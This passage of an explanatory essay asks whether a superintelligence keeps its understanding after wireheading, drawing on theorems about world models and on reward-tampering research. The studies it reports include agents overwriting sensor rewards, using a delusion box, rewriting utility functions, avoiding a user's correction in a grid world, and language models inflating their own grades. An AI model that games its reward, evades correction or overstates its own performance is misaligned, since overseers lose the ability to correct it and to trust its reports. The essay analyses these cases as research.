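Reflecting on its goals wouldn't change this. A system needs a standard to compare two goals, and until it changes its goal, it uses the standard it already has. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead will judge which goal would lead to more paperclips, and will usually keep its own. Häggström describes an exception, in which a more powerful machine offers the maximiser 10^17 paperclips for changing its goal and threatens to destroy paperclips if it refuses. The maximiser would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

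Häggström admits that his reply fails if three controversial claims are all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and anyone who knows them will act on them. Even then, humans might not be safe. If the true morality requires creating as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might convert all available matter, including us, into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Pearce discusses the same possibility and notes that it would eliminate all existing life. A painless conversion would be consistent with step 5, which forbids causing suffering but does not forbid killing.

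Pearce's step 4 is closest to the claim that moral knowledge makes people act on it. One version of this claim is moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which about 41% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards internalism, while about 45% favoured the opposite view. Many internalists accept only weaker versions, in which someone who is not psychologically normal may lack the motivation, or other motives may outweigh it.

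Dung grants the strong version for the sake of argument and finds that it still doesn't help. Internalists accept that a professor could write excellent papers on ethics and feel no inclination to behave well. They say only that the professor isn't making sincere moral judgments. They would have to say the same about a superintelligence that declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, which Dung writes is "not comforting".

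Pearce could likewise make step 4 true by definition if he said that anyone who remains unmoved by pain has not understood it. But step 2 would then be much harder to believe, because a system could lack this kind of understanding and be just as capable.

Dung also considers the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that sensitivity to moral considerations and sensitivity to evidence may develop together, so that removing one would seriously damage the other. Dung replies that this would at most make a superintelligence good at moral reasoning, a skill it could have without any wish to use it. Current training methods seem to keep skill and goals separate. Engineers can train a system to pursue almost any reward, and some systems that play video games have learned to circle indefinitely because that collects points. Dung leaves open whether a wide range of real-world abilities could also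 be trained with almost any reward.

*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) offers an argument that begins from the vagueness of goals rather than from moral truths. The goal of making as many paperclips as possible leaves open whether staples count, and whether a paperclip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or if no paper is left for it to hold. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so the system will have to learn what its goal is. This seems impossible at first, because learning requires a standard of correctness, and whatever standard the system used would seem to be its real goal.

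Petersen proposes coherence as the standard. The system looks for the version of its goal that best fits everything else it believes and wants, including what it will want later. Software can be copied and split, so there is no sharp line between a system's future selves and its descendants. Looking backwards, there is also no sharp line between the system and its designers, or between their goals and other people's. The system therefore ends up seeking a goal that fits with everyone's goals, which Petersen says is more or less what ethical reasoning is. A system with the goal of making paperclips would decide to make useful ones, which requires leaving some people alive to use them.

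The doubtful step is from consulting other people's goals to sharing them. A translator may read an author's letters to find out what a word meant without adopting the author's politics. Similarly, a system could study its designers' intentions to find out what they meant by "paperclip" without caring what else they wanted. Petersen allows that a perfectly coherent tyrant could want as much suffering as possible. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. His argument combines six claims, and if they were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 82% to give that result.

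Petersen also concedes that his argument doesn't cover goals simple enough for programmers to specify completely. A reward maximiser's goal may be one of these, since the number it maximises needs little interpretation. He speculates that even a system that had fixed its reward at the maximum might go through the equivalent of a scientific revolution and then have to work out again what its goal meant. But a system that had also erased its mathematics would be unlikely to start such a revolution.

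## Whether broad competence requires a model of the world

A system that has never felt pain might still predict what a person in pain will do. It is much harder to see how a system could manage without predicting anything. To drain a flooded mine, for example, it has to know what will happen when it starts the pumps. But in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and a robot can act intelligently just by sensing and reacting. A robot that turns left whenever it bumps into something will find its way out of many rooms without a map.

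*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a system that is good at a wide enough range of multi-step tasks cannot lose its whole picture of the world and stay as capable as before. Brooks's view, if it held for all intelligent behaviour, would imply that the example system could do this.

### The good regulator theorem

Their theorem has a well-known predecessor in a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps something within limits, such as a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C.

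The proof of the good regulator theorem establishes less than its title suggests. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that it covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". Richens and colleagues add that the proof shows only that such a regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. A device that did the same thing in every state would meet this condition, but few people would call it a model.

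There are also apparent counterexamples. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined a small vehicle with two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. It steers towards a lamp, yet nothing in it seems to represent where the lamp is.

Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem that allows for such cases. They count something as a good regulator if there is at least one starting point from which it and its surroundings stay within the limits for ever. An observer can then always describe the regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them as signals arrive. But these beliefs depend partly on how the observer describes the regulator, and they may be trivial. For example, a brick lying on a button keeps the button pressed, and an observer could describe the brick as having the single belief that nothing will push it off. The theorem also covers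 systems that regulate their own internal state, such as a machine that holds its reward at the maximum. Such a machine must therefore have a model in this sense, but the model may be as trivial as the brick's.

### Goals, depth and failure

Richens and colleagues set a much harder test than regulation. They consider a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. From a given state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, called the transition probability. They define a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities with a limit on the errors.

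A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state or taking a certain action there, or a choice between such sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

The failure rate, δ, limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible strategy. If the best strategy for a goal would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 succeeds at least 60% of the time. The agent must meet this standard for every goal up to depth n.

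Theorem 1 states that the choices of any such agent determine every transition probability to within

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where p is the true probability and p̂ is the estimate. The theorem holds however the agent works inside and however its builders trained it.

### Reading a probability off a choice

The proof consists of a method for extracting the probabilities. Suppose that pulling a lever starts an old pump with probability 0.3. A tester wants to learn this number from a robot that is good at using the pump, without looking inside the robot. The tester gives it a goal with two alternatives:

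- press the green button, then pull the lever ten times and have the pump start at most k times;
- press the red button, then pull the lever ten times and have the pump start more than k times.

The robot commits itself with its first action. If k is 2, the chance of at most two starts is 0.38 and the chance of more than two is 0.62, so a perfect agent presses red. If k is 3, the chances are 0.65 and 0.35, so it presses green. The tester raises k from 0 and notes where the robot switches from red to green. A perfect agent switches at the median number of starts, which here is 3. Dividing 3 by the ten pulls gives the correct estimate of 0.3. This goal has a depth of 21, because each of the ten pulls involves two sub-goals (returning to the lever and getting the required result) and pressing the button adds one more.

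The switch gives a less exact estimate when the robot is imperfect. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the worse alternative if it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. Using more pulls narrows the range. The tester can recover the whole world model by repeating the procedure for every action and outcome.

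The argument also implies that a system with a bad enough model must fail at something. Suppose the robot comes to believe that the pump starts 60% of the time. When k is 5, it will press red, betting on more than five starts. It will succeed about 5% of the time, although it could have succeeded 95% of the time.

### How accurate the model must be

The bound depends on how deep the agent's goals go, how often it fails, and how likely the transition is.

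| True probability p | Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 101 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 101 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 10,001 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 101 | 0.0045 |

An error limit of 0.71 is useless, because always guessing 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. At a depth of 101 the limit is fairly tight, even for an agent that succeeds only half as often as it could. An agent that achieves just 1% of the best possible success rate must still have an accurate model if it can do this for goals with 10,001 sub-goals.

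But for a rare transition, with a probability of 0.001, the error can be more than four times the probability. A perfect agent facing a choice like the one about the pump, but with 50 pulls, would give the same answer whether the probability was 0, 0.001 or 0.013. The goals would need a depth of about 200,000 to bring the limit on the error down to a tenth of the probability. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with limited foresight, or one that sometimes fails, need not learn every unlikely transition. A system could therefore run a power station very well for years without knowing how likely a particular kind of fire is. In a superintelligence, everyday performance would not reveal this gap in its knowledge of the world.

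### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method on a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, ranging from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering, and then recovered the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

With 500 steps of experience, the average error was 0.171 for goals of depth 10 and 0.155 for goals of depth 600. With 10,000 steps, the error was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 200, and deeper goals did not reduce it further. The remaining error probably came from gaps in the agents' own knowledge. In 10,000 steps an agent would try each action in each state about 100 times, and an estimate of a one-in-five chance from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03. The method therefore seems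 to have recovered nearly everything the agents had learned.

The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which made its failure rate 1 and meant the theorem guaranteed nothing. It was enough that the agents did well on average. But these agents had explicit world models, which they used for planning, so the experiment shows only that a tester can extract a model from an agent's choices. We have to rely on the proof for the claim that a model forms even in an agent that nobody designed to have one.

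### What kind of model this is

The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information. Richens and colleagues stress that it doesn't establish whether the agent uses this information to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. An enormous list that paired every goal with the right action would also meet the theorem's conditions. The model amounts to understanding in the sense of accurate prediction, and even then it may be only implicit.

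Brooks could accept much of this. He denied that a robot needs explicit representations, and the theorem doesn't imply that it does. It rules out a generally capable robot that has learned nothing about how its actions affect the world. Part of the remaining disagreement is about words. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people use "world model" for many different things, and that we can view even a policy (a rule for choosing actions) as implicitly containing one.

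Brooks's robots also learn about the world as they act, but the goals in the proof allow no time for this. The robot at the pump has to choose a button before it has ever pulled the lever. A system that had erased its knowledge would therefore fail at first, even if it could relearn what it had erased.

The converse of the theorem does not hold either, since an agent can have an excellent world model and still perform badly. Richens and colleagues mention planning errors as one possible cause. A robot might remember perfectly that the pump starts 30% of the time but be unable to tell whether it will probably start more than twice in ten tries. The example system would be in this position if it kept its picture of the world but lost even its built-in ability to compare quantities.

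A tester could use the method to look for some of the losses the example system might suffer. If the system has false beliefs but plans well with them, the tester can recover those beliefs and compare them with the facts. But the method works only if the agent pursues the goals it is given. A system that has maximised its own reward and ignores all requests gives the tester no choices to interpret.

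### Agents that look only one step ahead

The bound is undefined when n is 1, because it then divides by zero. Theorem 2 shows that a better proof could not fix this. If an agent's goals are all about the state that immediately follows its next action, its choices put no limit on any transition probability, even if it always chooses perfectly.

This is because the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. Suppose two levers start the pump equally often. Pulling the left one is then a perfect choice whether the levers work 1% or 99% of the time. From that choice, an observer can infer only that the right lever is no better.

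A system that only has to keep a button pressed may be in this position, since all it needs to do at each step is continue pressing. Keeping the button down for a million steps is a deep goal by the definition above, but it is a single goal that a fixed habit can achieve, and Theorem 1 requires competence at many different goals. The system would need to know much more if people tried to take the button away, since it might then have to predict what they would do.

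A wireheaded system could lose nearly all its knowledge of the world and still succeed perfectly by its own standard. Its success would therefore be no evidence that it was still a superintelligence. To find out, someone would have to test it on other tasks.

### Random choices and hidden states

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state of the world. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

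The result is weaker if the agent can choose at random. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between the green and red buttons would succeed half the time, whatever the value of k. Since no strategy succeeds more than 100% of the time, its failure rate would be at most 0.5, yet we could learn nothing about the pump from its choices. Cifuentes's theorem therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5, and its bound on the error is looser. For a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.4 and a depth of 101, the error can be as large as 0.18, compared with 0.09 for an agent that never chooses at random.

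More surprisingly, the theorem still holds if the agent can't see the true state of the world, even when every state looks the same to it. This works because the goals in the proof have no deadline. An agent that can't tell where it is can wander at random until it happens to have pulled the lever ten times. Its only real decision is which button to press at the start, and for that, Cifuentes writes, "the only thing that the agent must understand is the arithmetic". It could even achieve the goal without ever knowing that it had. Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if the agent also had to achieve its goals quickly.

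The result fails if the goals are about what the agent observes rather than the true state of the world. If everything looks the same to an agent and it only has to produce certain observations, it has no use for the true probabilities. This matters for a reward maximiser because its reward is a signal it receives. Such a system needs an accurate picture of the world only to the extent that the signal still depends on the world or the system is also good at other goals.

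Cifuentes also shows that an agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than Theorem 1 assumes. The goal about ten pulls of the lever covers all 1,024 possible sequences of starts and failures. A simpler goal offers just two sequences, such as one start or three failures in a row. If the pump starts 30% of the time, the chance of three failures in a row is 34%, so a perfect agent bets on them. The chance of four in a row is 24%, so it bets on the single start instead. These two bets show that the pump's chance of starting is between about 28% and 32%.

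A more serious objection is that perhaps no real agent is reliably good at all the goals the theorem requires. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that when an agent falls short of this standard, its choices can fit a model that differs from the true one, so no method that uses only those choices can be sure of getting every transition right. The paper argues that general agents are typically close to perfect only at critical points, and it offers guarantees for those points. For example, a delivery robot might choose very well at the one bridge that all its routes cross, but carelessly in the side streets. Its choices would reveal a good model of the bridge but perhaps not of the streets. The experiment with 20 states is more encouraging, but a world that small has few non-critical points.

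An agent needs to know more to cope with changes in its environment than to pursue new goals in the same one. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces a line of results from Conant and Ashby to the present, including a 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt. They proved that an agent that does well under a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned roughly what causes what. Transition probabilities alone may not be enough to determine this. An agent could learn from them that fire and smoke appear together, but it needs to know which causes the other to predict what will happen when somebody switches on a smoke machine.

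### Whether predicting well means grasping laws

A world model of this kind could be just a table of probabilities, with no laws of nature in it. The table for the experiment's world, which has 20 states and 5 actions, has 2,000 entries. But a control room with 100 switches has 2^100 states, about 1.3 × 10^30, and no system could store a table that large. A competent system there must work out the probabilities from something more compact. Newton's laws are compact in this way, which suggests that a broadly competent system would have to grasp laws like them.

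The planetary network in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* gives reason to doubt that broad competence requires a model of the world. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, yet it showed little sign of using Newton's mechanics. To find out what it used instead, Vafa and colleagues gave it a small amount of data on the gravitational force on a planet and studied how it predicted the rest. In Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

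The researchers then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. For one sample of solar systems, the best formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, so distance had no effect. Five samples produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. When the researchers instead gave a simple statistical method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law all five times. The network seemed to be using separate rules that each worked for particular cases.

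They found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on records of games chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. But when the researchers trained them further to reconstruct the board, the networks often got the pieces wrong even though they got the set of legal moves right. The networks had learned little about the board beyond what their task required.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor. Newton's law almost certainly appeared many times in the models' training text, so they may have learned the law but failed to recognize that it applied. Much stronger models have since replaced them.

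The planetary network failed partly because of how it received its data. In the follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu and colleagues explain that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given the network a separate symbol for each. The network had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places, and it only partly succeeded. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that the network would learn to correct small errors before they grew.

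What their networks learned then depended on how many past positions they were given. A network given only the last two positions represented the gravitational forces almost perfectly in its internal activity. Two positions are enough for Newton's mechanics because they give the planet's location and velocity. A network given 100 positions represented the forces less well, but it represented the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, much as in Kepler's account of orbits. It also predicted better, because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of noise.

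In this case, the network that predicted more accurately captured the forces less well. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a system that has found the underlying mechanism can cope with situations completely unlike its training, though they did not test this. The idea is plausible, because if a second star passed close to the planet, the planet would no longer follow an ellipse that the Keplerian network could fit, but Newton's laws would still apply.

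These networks also only observe planets and never act on them. By Theorem 1, a system that had to steer a spacecraft would need to accurately predict the effect of firing the engines at any point on its path as well. As the range of goals and actions grows, a patchwork of special rules becomes harder to maintain, and a few general laws become more useful. Theorem 1 does not exclude a large enough patchwork. But we expect a superintelligence to surpass humans in physics, among other fields, and much of a physicist's work is finding the laws that make such a patchwork unnecessary.

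## What wireheading does to a system's understanding

The example system needs a good world model to take control of its own reward, because it has to predict how changing the machinery will affect the reward number. Once it has control, it may keep using that model, ignore it, corrupt it or cut off its own inputs. The outcome depends on which part of itself it changes and on what else relies on that part.

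### Overwriting the reward

The simplest way to wirehead is to replace the incoming reward with the highest possible number and leave everything else unchanged. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) includes a small demonstration of this. An approximation of AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure, explores a grid maze, planning six moves ahead. One tile hides a dispenser that rewards the agent for standing on it.

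The maze also contains a tile that lets the agent alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads about 10^16. At first the agent searches for the dispenser. When the special tile comes within six moves, it gives up the search and goes straight to the tile. Aslanides writes that the agent then loses interest in doing anything useful because "every action is bliss".

The agent's knowledge made this possible. If it could not have predicted what the tile would do, or found a path to it, it would have had no reason to go there. The agent keeps this knowledge after the change. It still has its map and can still plan, but all plans now score the same, so its choices no longer depend on what it knows. It also doesn't need a false belief about arithmetic, because its reward only has to be at the top of the program's scale, and it can still know that larger numbers exist.

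A wireheaded agent does lose one source of information, its reward. In these mazes only the reward distinguishes a dispenser from an empty tile, so once every tile gives a reward of 10^16, the agent can never find out where the dispenser is. If it forgot that it had altered the signal, it might conclude that every tile was a dispenser. A superintelligence with cameras and instruments would have little need for the information its reward used to provide.

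The agent in the maze already had a working model when it reached the tile. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested what happens when a system can satisfy itself before it has learned much. In one task, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides a reward for reaching the goal, it has three artificial needs, which grow over time. It relieves them by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need starts at 0.5, and the agent's "drive", D, is the sum of their squares, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Each step pays the amount by which D falls. Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel:

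(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D₍T−1₎ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T ≤ 0.75.

However the agent cheats, it can't earn more than 0.75 in total from its needs.

Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that resets all three needs to zero. The best strategy uses this action once or twice and still solves the task, for a total of at least 1.46 in every layout Metoyer checked. But agents with the action learned to solve the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, agents learned in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it. The agents with the reset kept choosing almost at random. A penalty of 0.1 for each use restored learning in every run of the first task.

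One likely reason is that when the needs are at zero, picking up the key relieves none of them, so the agent gets no early reward for a useful step. This can't be the whole explanation, because in one comparison agents with no needs solved the task in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with resettable needs solved it in only 1 of 20. Metoyer sees the closest parallel in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which found that training locked language models into locally rewarding strategies before the models discovered safer ones.

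Metoyer's agents never understood keys and doors, so they didn't lose that understanding. A system that learns to wirehead early may stay ignorant, but the example system had already surpassed humans in every field.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) consider an agent that can alter all of its own observations. A "delusion box" sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent chooses an action and a program for the box. The program converts what the world sends into what the agent receives, and at the start it passes everything on unchanged. Ring and Orseau compare four agents that plan in the same way but have different aims.

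The reinforcement-learning agent tries to maximize reward, which is one part of what it observes, so it programs the box to replace that part with 1, the maximum. If r is the average reward it expects without the box, it will start using the box by the time its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r). For example, an agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box will start using it by the time it is about 67% sure that the box exists.

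The goal-seeking agent aims to observe as soon as possible that it has achieved some goal, so it programs the box to show it the shortest series of observations that counts as success. The prediction-seeking agent aims to predict its next observation correctly, so it programs the box to produce a sequence that it can always predict.

All three agents use the box, but it affects their understanding differently. As Ring and Orseau point out, the reinforcement-learning agent can still reason and receive information from the world, since it only needs to change the reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the world's signals with their own, which cuts their senses off from the world.

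The agents use the delusion box because they know what it does, so using it doesn't require a false belief. Suppose a goal-seeking agent wants to see twelve trucks in the yard and uses the box to see them. It would know that it had invented those trucks, but it would have no idea how many were really there. Its knowledge of the yard would go out of date, and would turn into false belief only if the agent forgot about the box or assumed that nothing outside had changed.

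The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) introduced this type of agent, which aims to explore its world fully instead of collecting rewards. It starts with a prior probability for every environment it might be in and tries to rule out as many as it can. Its utility is minus the total prior probability of the environments that still fit its observations. If eight environments are equally likely at first, an observation that fits only two of them raises its utility from −1 to −1/4.

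Observations that the agent wrote for itself rule out very little, because they would look the same in every environment that contains a delusion box. At best, they can confirm that there is a box. The agent has to look at the world to learn which of those environments it is in. Ring and Orseau's argument strictly covers an idealised agent that plans with full knowledge of its environment, and it implies only that this agent won't use the box consistently. They expect an agent that is still learning to behave in much the same way.

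Seeking surprises can also be a weakness. Aslanides put several knowledge-seeking agents in a maze with a source of random noise. Those that sought improbable observations fixated on the noise and stopped exploring, because noise is always hard to predict. An agent that instead sought observations that would change its beliefs explored normally. A knowledge-seeking goal protects a system's understanding best when it rewards learning and not just surprise.

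### Rewriting the utility function

A system can also change its standard of success rather than its observations. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical, generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The agent discovers a bug that lets it type a command to set its utility to 1 whatever happens. Whether it types the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

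In their model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of what the agent will be like at the next step. They distinguish three types of agent, which calculate the value Q of an action differently. In simplified notation:

- hedonistic: Q = E[u_next(h) + γ × V(h, π)]
- ignorant: Q = E[u_now(h) + γ × V(h, π)]
- realistic: Q = E[u_now(h) + γ × V(h, π_next)]

E is the expected value, and h is the history up to and including the next observation. Before the change, the agent has utility function u_now and policy π, the rule it uses to choose actions. After the change, these are u_next and π_next. V is the value of everything that comes later, calculated in the same way, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later events less weight.

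Suppose γ is 0.9, so that a steady utility of c per move has a discounted total of c/(1 − 0.9) = 10c. Suppose also that honest chess yields 0.5 per move, and that after typing the command the agent would play carelessly and get only 0.1 per move by the old standard.

| Agent | Value of typing the command | Value of playing on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10, by the new utility function | 5 | Types it |
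| Ignorant | 5, because it expects to go on playing well | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 1, because it foresees careless play and judges it by the old utility function | 5 | Refuses |

Everitt and colleagues assume that self-modification doesn't change the agent's beliefs. The hedonistic agent therefore still knows how to play chess after typing the command, but it no longer has a reason to play well. Because their theorems rely on this assumption, they can't show whether real systems would also keep their knowledge.

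A real program, Eurisko, once did something similar, as Yampolskiy recounts in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*. Douglas Lenat developed it in the late 1970s to make discoveries in many fields, and it could change its own rules of judgment. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find in the morning that it had shut itself off. It had come to value making no errors as highly as making productive discoveries, and the easiest way to make no errors was to do nothing. In Lenat's account, it had changed its standards but not its knowledge of the fields it worked on.

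The ignorant agent is in more danger of losing its understanding, which can happen without wireheading. It predicts the future as if its actions could not affect how it will choose later. It would therefore expect to keep solving equations after erasing its knowledge of mathematics, and would see no harm in erasing it. Everitt and colleagues list self-damage as this agent's main risk.

The realistic agent foresees such damage and avoids it, but it may still stop learning. Exploration usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent whose designers made it explore may rewrite itself to stop. It could then be stuck permanently with a mistaken world model, even though it never tampered with its reward.

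### Tampering with the reward process

In the cases so far, the system has changed its reward, its senses or its goal in a single step. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) examines the process that produces a reward in more detail. A system may tamper with the reward function (the program that calculates the reward), the feedback people use to correct that program, or the information the program receives.

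Their main example is an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its designers want diamonds in a goal area, and no rocks. The reward at each step is

R = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area).

The numbers a and b can each be +1 or −1, and the agent can flip them by standing on certain tiles. The program starts with the wrong settings, a = −1 and b = +1, but the user corrects them if the agent visits. With one diamond and two rocks on the grid, an agent that accepts the correction can earn at most 1 per step. Avoiding the user counts as tampering with the feedback, and it lets the agent earn 2 by collecting the rocks. Setting both numbers to +1 counts as tampering with the reward function, and it lets the agent earn 3 by collecting everything.

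After the tampering, this agent still has to plan how to push heavy objects around a grid, and it uses all its knowledge to do so. So a system that rewrites its reward function may suffer none of the five kinds of loss. Disuse follows only if the new reward no longer depends on what the system does.

In another version of the example, the agent and the reward function share a camera that shows four tiles. The agent can add fake diamonds to the picture, as if it had taped small photographs to the lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four tiles with fakes and then going to the goal area. Because the fakes block its view, it would presumably have to find its way there from memory.

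Everitt and colleagues analyse this case with a causal diagram. In it, the agent's first action affects the states of the world and the lens, which together determine the next observation. That observation affects the reward and the agent's next action, which influences later rewards. The agent can therefore raise its reward through the world, by moving real diamonds, or through the lens, by adding fake ones.

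The arrow from the observation to the next action means that the agent needs to see in order to act well, so it has a reason to keep the lens clear. If the reward function has its own camera, this reason disappears, because the agent can cover that camera and still see with its own. Sharing a camera therefore makes tampering less attractive, but an agent that tampers anyway does more damage to its own knowledge.

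One way to prevent tampering with the inputs is to base the reward on what the agent believes. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes defining utility over the model of the environment that the agent infers from its observations. An agent that has taped fake diamonds to its lens knows they are fake, so its beliefs about real diamonds don't change, and neither does its reward.

But this makes the world model part of the reward process. Everitt and colleagues note that one model might represent 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the model switches from one code to the other and the reward function doesn't, the agent will start to pursue the opposite of what it pursued before. An agent that foresees this has a reason to preserve its model.

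An agent that judged the future as the hedonistic chess player does would have a reason to wirehead by corrupting its model instead. It could replace its knowledge with whichever beliefs brought the most reward, such as the belief that the goal area was already full of diamonds. Yampolskiy describes a related danger, that a clever agent might deliberately change its ontology (its scheme of what kinds of things exist) to disable part of its reward mechanism. For example, a system that lost reward for every human it injured might drop the category "human".

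### When one part outgrows the rest

A system might also wirehead because of a mismatch between its parts. *Superintelligence and wireheading*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, divides an imagined AI into parts that interpret evidence, suggest plans, predict results, rate the predicted results and choose a plan. It considers what could happen if one part became far more powerful than the others.

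If the predicting part gains a huge amount of computing power, its old rules of thumb may fail when it applies them to trillions more possibilities. With only a rough idea of what a human is, it might find humans everywhere and predict that rocks and waterfalls will answer questions. The system would have false beliefs about the world without having tampered with its reward. Armstrong thinks such a system would usually be useless but harmless.

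If instead the part that chooses plans becomes very good at predicting the ratings, it might choose plans that inflate later ratings or rewire the part that gives them. This is essentially wireheading, but the parts that interpret evidence and predict results could stay accurate.

A critic asked why the choosing part would aim at future ratings when its job is to make a good choice now. The critic also thought that trouble between mismatched parts is an ordinary engineering problem and hardly deserves to be called wireheading. The first objection is good, because Armstrong's argument needs the part to acquire an aim of its own. But a part can exploit a rating system without aiming at anything, as also happened in Eurisko, which gave credit to rules that had proposed other successful rules. One rule only looked for highly rated rules and listed itself among their proposers. It earned a very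 high rating because it appeared to be partly responsible for everything good that happened. Eurisko was then wrong about which of its rules were useful, which could well have made it worse at finding new ones.

### Language models that reward themselves

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can let a model set its own reward and measure how well it does its task. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news story in one sentence. In the control condition, an outside score determined the reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but this grade did not affect the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade was the reward.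 Each run lasted 500 rounds.

Africa and Ting had proved that inflating the grade is the best strategy when the grade is the reward. If honest work earns at most r, which is less than 1, a model loses at least 1 − r each time it grades itself honestly instead of awarding itself 1. Consistent with this, when Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while the summaries' accuracy score stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20.

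The gap between grade and accuracy was about 0.92 for summaries but about 0.20 for film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer. Some of the gap for summaries was ordinary overconfidence, since their grades were about 0.55 too high even when they had no effect on the reward.

In this experiment, the models reported better performance, but there is little sign that their actual performance fell. Africa and Ting write that accuracy stagnated, which suggests that Llama mainly failed to improve rather than lost an ability. Nothing in the selfgrade condition rewarded a better summary. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

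Performance did fall in a different kind of experiment. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a model answer each mathematics problem 32 times, treated its most common answer as correct, and rewarded every attempt that agreed with it. This worked at first, because the most common answer is right more often than a typical single attempt. Accuracy on new problems roughly doubled at its peak, although the model was never shown the correct answers. But on one large set of problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question, which raised the reward because its attempts at each problem now agreed.

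In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried this reward on several models, and only those specialised in mathematics improved. When they instead rewarded models for confidence in their own answers, performance collapsed in every setting.

A collapse like this could mean that the model has lost its mathematics or that it has stopped giving the answers it could still work out. Tests on other material help to tell these apart. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports scores for one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, before and after training on mathematics problems made it collapse:

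| Reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (CRUX) | Many subjects (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the most common answer | 73.4 → 2.8 | 53.0 → 52.8 | 51.1 → 50.2 |
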